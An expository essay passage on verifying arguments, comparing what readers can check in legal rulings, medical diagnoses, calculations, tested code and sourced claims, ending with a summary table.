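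Legal systems don't rely entirely on Wasserstrom's distinction. A judge with a financial stake in a case has to step aside, even if the opinion would have been excellent. This rule makes sense because an opinion contains judgements that nobody else can fully check, so readers have to rely on how the judge reached them.

The medical system's answer usually gets less scrutiny than a contested ruling. The doctor can look for defeaters, but nobody has the job of arguing that the drug caused the symptoms. A hospital could give that job to a second doctor or another model. They would need the whole chart, because if they saw only the displayed argument, they could attack its logic but might never learn about the drug.

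### What a reader has to check

Other kinds of argument fall between a proof and a diagnosis. Some calculations are easier to check than to find. It takes some work to discover that 2,021 = 43 × 47, but anyone can check it by multiplying the two factors, even if the author guessed them. In applied work, the inputs are usually the weak point. For example, a flawless calculation gives the wrong dose if it uses the wrong patient's weight.

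Tests of computer code are closer to examples than to a proof. A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year gives the right answer for 2020, 2023 and 2024, but the wrong one for 1900. Passing the first three tests is even weaker evidence if the author saw them while writing the program, because the author could have adjusted the code until it passed. A reader can get stronger evidence by running new tests, especially on unusual inputs.

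When a factual claim cites a source, the reader first has to check that the source exists. Retraction Watch reports an audit in which about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. A real source may still fail to support the claim. In *Semantic Chains*, Andreev (2026) separates the facts a search finds from those that justify an answer, and adds that shortening a text must not turn a supposition into an assertion. For example, a source stating that a drug may cause a rash doesn't support the claim that the drug caused a particular patient's rash.

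| Type of argument | What a reader must check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Written proof | That the premises are true and every step follows | How the author found it, which doesn't matter if the proof is valid |
| Machine-checked proof | That the formal statement and its definitions match the claim, and that there are no gaps or extra axioms | Whether any written proof that comes with it is correct |
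| Calculation | The inputs, the choice of formula and the arithmetic | Errors in how somebody measured or recorded the inputs |
| Tested code | What the tests cover, and whether the author could fit the code to them | How the code behaves on inputs that nobody has tried |
| Sourced factual claim | That the source exists, is reliable and supports the claim as worded | Contrary sources that the author found and left out |
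| Clinical or legal judgement | The facts and rules cited, and what someone with the full record would say against the conclusion | Evidence missing from the record, impressions that nobody else can check, and what actually decided the matter |
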